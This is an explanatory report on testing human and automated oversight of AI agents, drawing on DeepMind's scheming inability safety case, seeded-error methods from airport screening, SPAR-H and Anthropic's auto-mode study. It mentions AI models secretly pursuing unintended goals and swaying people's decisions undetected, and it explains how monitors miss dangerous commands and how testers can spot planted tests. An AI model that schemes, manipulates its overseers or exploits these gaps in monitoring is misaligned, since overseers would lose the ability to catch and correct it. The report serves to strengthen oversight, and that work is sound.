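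| | What must be true | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Reviewers recognise a wrong payment and feel free to stop it | Results on planted wrong payments; records of how managers treated people who blocked a correct one | Managers rate reviewers on speed |
| Interface | The screen shows the account owner from the bank's records | Tests in which the agent's summary is false | The agent can change what the screen shows |
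| Workload | Reviewers have two minutes for each request | Logs of queue length and time spent | The number of requests doubles |
| Power to stop | No money moves until a reviewer answers | Attempts to push a payment through without an answer | Unanswered requests go through after ten minutes |

The last defeater is easy to overlook. If unanswered requests go through, the company would still lose money on wrong payments waiting in the queue, even if reviewers caught every one they opened.

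### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, the model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own circumstances, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

DeepMind's scheming inability safety case depends partly on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found this oversight "insufficiently specified". DeepMind had not set out who would review the model's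 work, who could approve its actions, how quickly anyone could intervene, whom a reviewer should alert or how to shut the model down. Without those details, nobody can measure how often reviewers would catch harmful behaviour, because there is no particular reviewer, screen or workload to test.

The reviewers also doubted the comparison with human employees. AI systems work faster and can produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If AI also helps write the monitoring and logging software that later checks it, the oversight is no longer independent of the AI.

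Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples that involved no stealth, but only one meets their own definition of severe harm, which is roughly losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which is below the threshold. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone.

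The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had unpublished details. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or had written it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. DeepMind had itself listed several of the objections about oversight, but listing an objection doesn't answer it, and the company gave no estimate of the remaining risk.

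They recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what would end its validity sooner. The same applies to the payment reviewers, whose safety case might no longer be valid if the agent is replaced with a new version or the approval screen changes.

### What to measure

Testers need to measure catch rate and false alarms together, preferably on matched cases. Wu and colleagues paired each task that had hidden damage with one in which the same command was harmless. An automated approver called TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands and at least one command in 87% of the tasks, but it blocked the damaging command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. It blocked the matching harmless commands at exactly the same rate, so a person who refused requests at random could produce a similar record.

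Test material can distort these figures. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that language models acting as approvers refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The figure was about 2% after excluding an artefact caused by placeholders in the test material.

Hossain and colleagues also measured whether people understood the requests and whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Confidence matters because a reviewer who is wrong but certain has no reason to ask a colleague.

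Time to intervene runs from the moment the danger becomes visible to the moment the harmful action stops. It includes noticing, deciding and waiting for the stop to take effect. An average can hide failures. Suppose harm occurs after 60 seconds and a typical response takes 30, but one response in five takes 90. The safeguard then fails a fifth of the time. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping the orders after five minutes instead of 45 would have saved roughly $400 million.

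Recovery is how much of the missed harm somebody later finds and reverses, and how long that takes. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong payments and the bank gets back half of the rest, the company loses 20% of the money instead of 40%. The only convincing way to test recovery is to carry it out, for example by restoring a deleted database from its backup. Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button doesn't prove effective control, and that a single successful demonstration doesn't establish how often something works.

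### Predicting human error in nuclear power

Designers sometimes need an error rate before they have anything to measure. Nuclear engineers estimate one using human reliability analysis, in which they assign a probability to each important way an operator could fail and include it in the wider calculation of accident risk.

A guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one widely used method, SPAR-H. The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosing a problem, taking an action or both. They then rate conditions such as the time available, stress, complexity and the quality of the displays. Each rating multiplies a base error rate. Finally, the analyst adjusts for dependence, because an error is more likely when the person, or a colleague they are relying on, has just made one.

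SPAR-H assigns diagnosis a base error rate of 1 in 100. High stress doubles this and a highly complex situation multiplies it by 5, which gives 1 in 10. Suppose a second operator with the same error rate checks the first. If their errors are independent, both fail 1 time in 100. If the second relies heavily on the first, SPAR-H's formula for "high dependence" puts the second operator's chance of failing when the first has failed at (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%. Both then fail 5.5 times in 100.

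These numbers are uncertain even in nuclear power. In an international study that the NRC summarised, researchers compared several methods' predictions with what real crews did in a simulator, and found both strengths and weaknesses in the methods. The NRC has since developed a method called IDHEAS-ECA for a wider range of situations, including external events and reactor shutdowns. It also commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA adjusts error rates for working conditions.

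The uncertainty is much greater for new tasks. Base rates and multipliers developed for trained operators who follow written procedures in a control room may barely apply to a programmer approving an agent's commands. An analyst who rated that job as a stressful, highly complex diagnosis would predict a miss rate of 10%, but Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The comparison is a little unfair because the testers had no plant to protect, but the analyst would have had no way to tell from the method how far off the estimate was. Human reliability analysis is still useful for finding the conditions most likely to cause trouble and for comparing two designs, but it can't replace a measurement.

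### Seeded errors in airport X-ray screening

A seeded error is a known fault placed in overseers' work to test whether they notice it. The idea predates its use in airports. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, by Mackie, Wylie and Smith, describes four experiments that tried it on sonar operators.

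Airports call their version threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. The airport keeps libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats, with each object shown from four angles.
2. As real bags pass through the machine, the software picks about 3% of them at random and adds a threat to the image on the screen.
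3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a planted one. If so, the image disappears and the screener examines the real bag again.
4. The software records each hit or miss. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must have extra training.
5. The airport replaces at least a tenth of the images every year.

A company could do the same with an agent's requests for approval by mixing fake requests for wrong payments into the real queue and making sure that approving one moves no money. It should also plant unusual but correct payments to measure false alarms, because reviewers judged only on how many wrong payments they catch have an incentive to be suspicious of everything. Airport systems of this kind don't measure false alarms well. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids, and the software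 can't distinguish those rejections from mistaken suspicions.

Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images, seen by 728 screeners over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so a screener who scores 90% won't necessarily find 90% of real bombs.

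It is less clear whether planted images make screeners better at finding real threats. Their hit rate rose over the four years, but this could reflect skill, better recruitment or familiarity with the same images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without planted images. In the laboratory, showing people frequent targets and giving them feedback did help them find rare ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

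### When staff learn to spot the tests

A gun planted in an X-ray image to test screeners may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a neatly packed tray. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

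Visible flaws in the fake threats inserted into X-ray images could inflate screeners' scores and train them to look for signs of a test instead of real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured the first effect with 83 screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through objects were not. They estimate that removing the alignment flaws would raise the airport's miss rate slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. The study couldn't show whether years of flawed images had changed how screeners search.

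The feedback can also mislead screeners. A screener who presses the button and learns that the software planted no threat may conclude that the bag is safe, when it needs to be opened because the suspected threat could be real. Covert tests with real objects help because they give screeners a reason to expect threats that the software didn't plant.

For payment requests, the equivalent flaw might be a supplier missing from the company's directory, or a test that always arrives on the hour. A company can reduce the problem by basing planted requests on past mistakes and near misses. It can also ask experienced reviewers to pick the planted requests out of a mixed set. If they can do this more often than chance without checking whether the payments are right, the planted requests are too easy to recognize and need improving.

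### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches every one of *n* planted errors. If their true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Sixty tests without a miss support the claim that reviewers miss no more than 5% of wrong payments. If they miss one, the same claim requires about 95 tests. Ten tests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate as high as about 26% (the 3/*n* approximation gives 30%, but it is rough when *n* is small).

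If 2% of the 100 hourly requests are planted, the team as a whole gets 16 tests in an eight-hour day and reaches 60 in four days. Four reviewers who share the work see four tests a day each, so it takes 15 working days for each of them to reach 60. Comparing individuals fairly takes even longer. Buser and colleagues studied the reliability of screeners' scores, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Screeners had to see 214 planted images each, on average, to reach that level, and in the last six months of the study more than four fifths of them had seen too few.

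The same formula limits what testing can prove about catastrophes. According to Barrett and colleagues, systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion tests without a miss, or about 5,700 years at one test a minute, so a company that needs this level of safety can't establish it from a reviewer's test scores, however good they are.

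### How much work a reviewer can take

Test results apply only to the workload the company tested. If the agent sends 100 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review, it creates 200 minutes of reviewing every hour. That is 3.3 people's work, so the company needs four reviewers, or five if each spends 15 minutes an hour on breaks and other tasks.

With only three reviewers, the queue would grow by 10 requests an hour. More likely, the reviewers would speed up until it stopped growing, and the average review would fall to 108 seconds. A single reviewer would have 36 seconds per request. The approval log would still look normal, because every request would have a reviewer's name beside it.

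The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government. The report recommends a fixed limit on each reviewer's load, based on how risky the requests are. To see whether reviewers are coping, an organisation should track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each, how often they overrule the agent or refer a case upwards, and what share of seeded errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

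Making the agents wait is the most valuable part of this advice, because otherwise reviewers cope with any surge by reading less. Several of the measures are ambiguous on their own. For example, reviewers may overrule the agent less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking its work, and only the seeded errors can show which.

Reid and colleagues also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what reviewers catch at normal speed. The difference estimates how much the workload impairs review. In another exercise, reviewers reconstruct a finished job and identify where they could have intervened. These controls are sensible, but Reid and colleagues don't test whether they reduce harm, and each organisation has to find its own limit.

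EU rules already limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. In a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, screeners' hit rate on planted images dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster as the shift went on. If the payment reviewers alternated 20 minutes of reviewing with 20 minutes of something else, the company would need seven of them.

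### What a person adds to an automated check

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers shows how much a person adds to an automated check, because auto mode judged the same dangerous commands.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. People stopped 6 of those, leaving 110, or 10.4%. Adding a person to the check therefore stopped about one more dangerous command in every 175.

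If the failures had been independent, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed, the same share as they stopped overall. That would have been about 16 commands, giving a combined miss rate of 0.110 × 0.864, or 9.5%. The difference from the actual rate looks small because these people stopped so few commands overall. But they stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check stopped and only 5.2% of those it missed, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps both missed some of the same commands because those commands looked harmless.

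A person had an 86% chance of missing a command overall and a 95% chance when the check had already missed it. The formula for high dependence in SPAR-H, a method nuclear analysts use to estimate human error, gives 93% for the second figure.

The reviewer's low catch rate matters more than the dependence between the reviewer's misses and the check's. In the best result from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers stopped 76% of dangerous commands. A reviewer that good would cut the combined miss rate from 11.0% to 2.6% if their misses were independent of the check's. A company should test both safeguards on the same seeded errors and count how many get past both, because multiplying the two separate miss rates assumes the misses are independent, which nobody has measured.

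### Stakes, slow decline and attackers who adapt

The artificial setting of Anthropic's study may have made some testers careless and others more careful, so the size and direction of the error are unknown. Planting errors in live work largely avoids this problem because reviewers have to treat every request as real. But this method can't easily reproduce the pressure from an angry executive who wants a payment sent before a deal collapses, and a reviewer who blocks planted errors every week may still give in to that executive.

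Slow decline is hard to see in small samples. With 20 planted errors a month, a team with a 90% catch rate finds 18 on average. If the rate falls to 80%, it finds 16. Chance often moves the monthly count by one or two, so a manager could dismiss the drop as bad luck. With 200 planted errors a month, the averages would be 180 and 160, a gap that chance would rarely produce. (These figures are invented too.) Some of each month's tests should be new, because people may get better at recognising familiar tests while they get worse at the job, which can hide a decline completely.

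The 3/*n* rule is least reliable against attackers, because it assumes that the next dangerous request will resemble the tests, and attackers look for kinds of requests that the tests left out. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, Apollo tried new ones that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Anthropic warns against treating the overall miss rate of 7% in these tests as the rate in real use. A human reviewer's score depends just as much on who wrote the tests.

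Companies can test their reviewers by hiring people to try to deceive them. They should let these testers change tactics after each refusal, as a criminal would, and report how many attempts it took to succeed. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes lockouts and rate limits that reduce an attacker's chances. If a reviewer stops 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has about a 50% chance of getting at least one through. Locking the requester out after three refusals cuts that chance to 14%, provided that they can't come back under another name.
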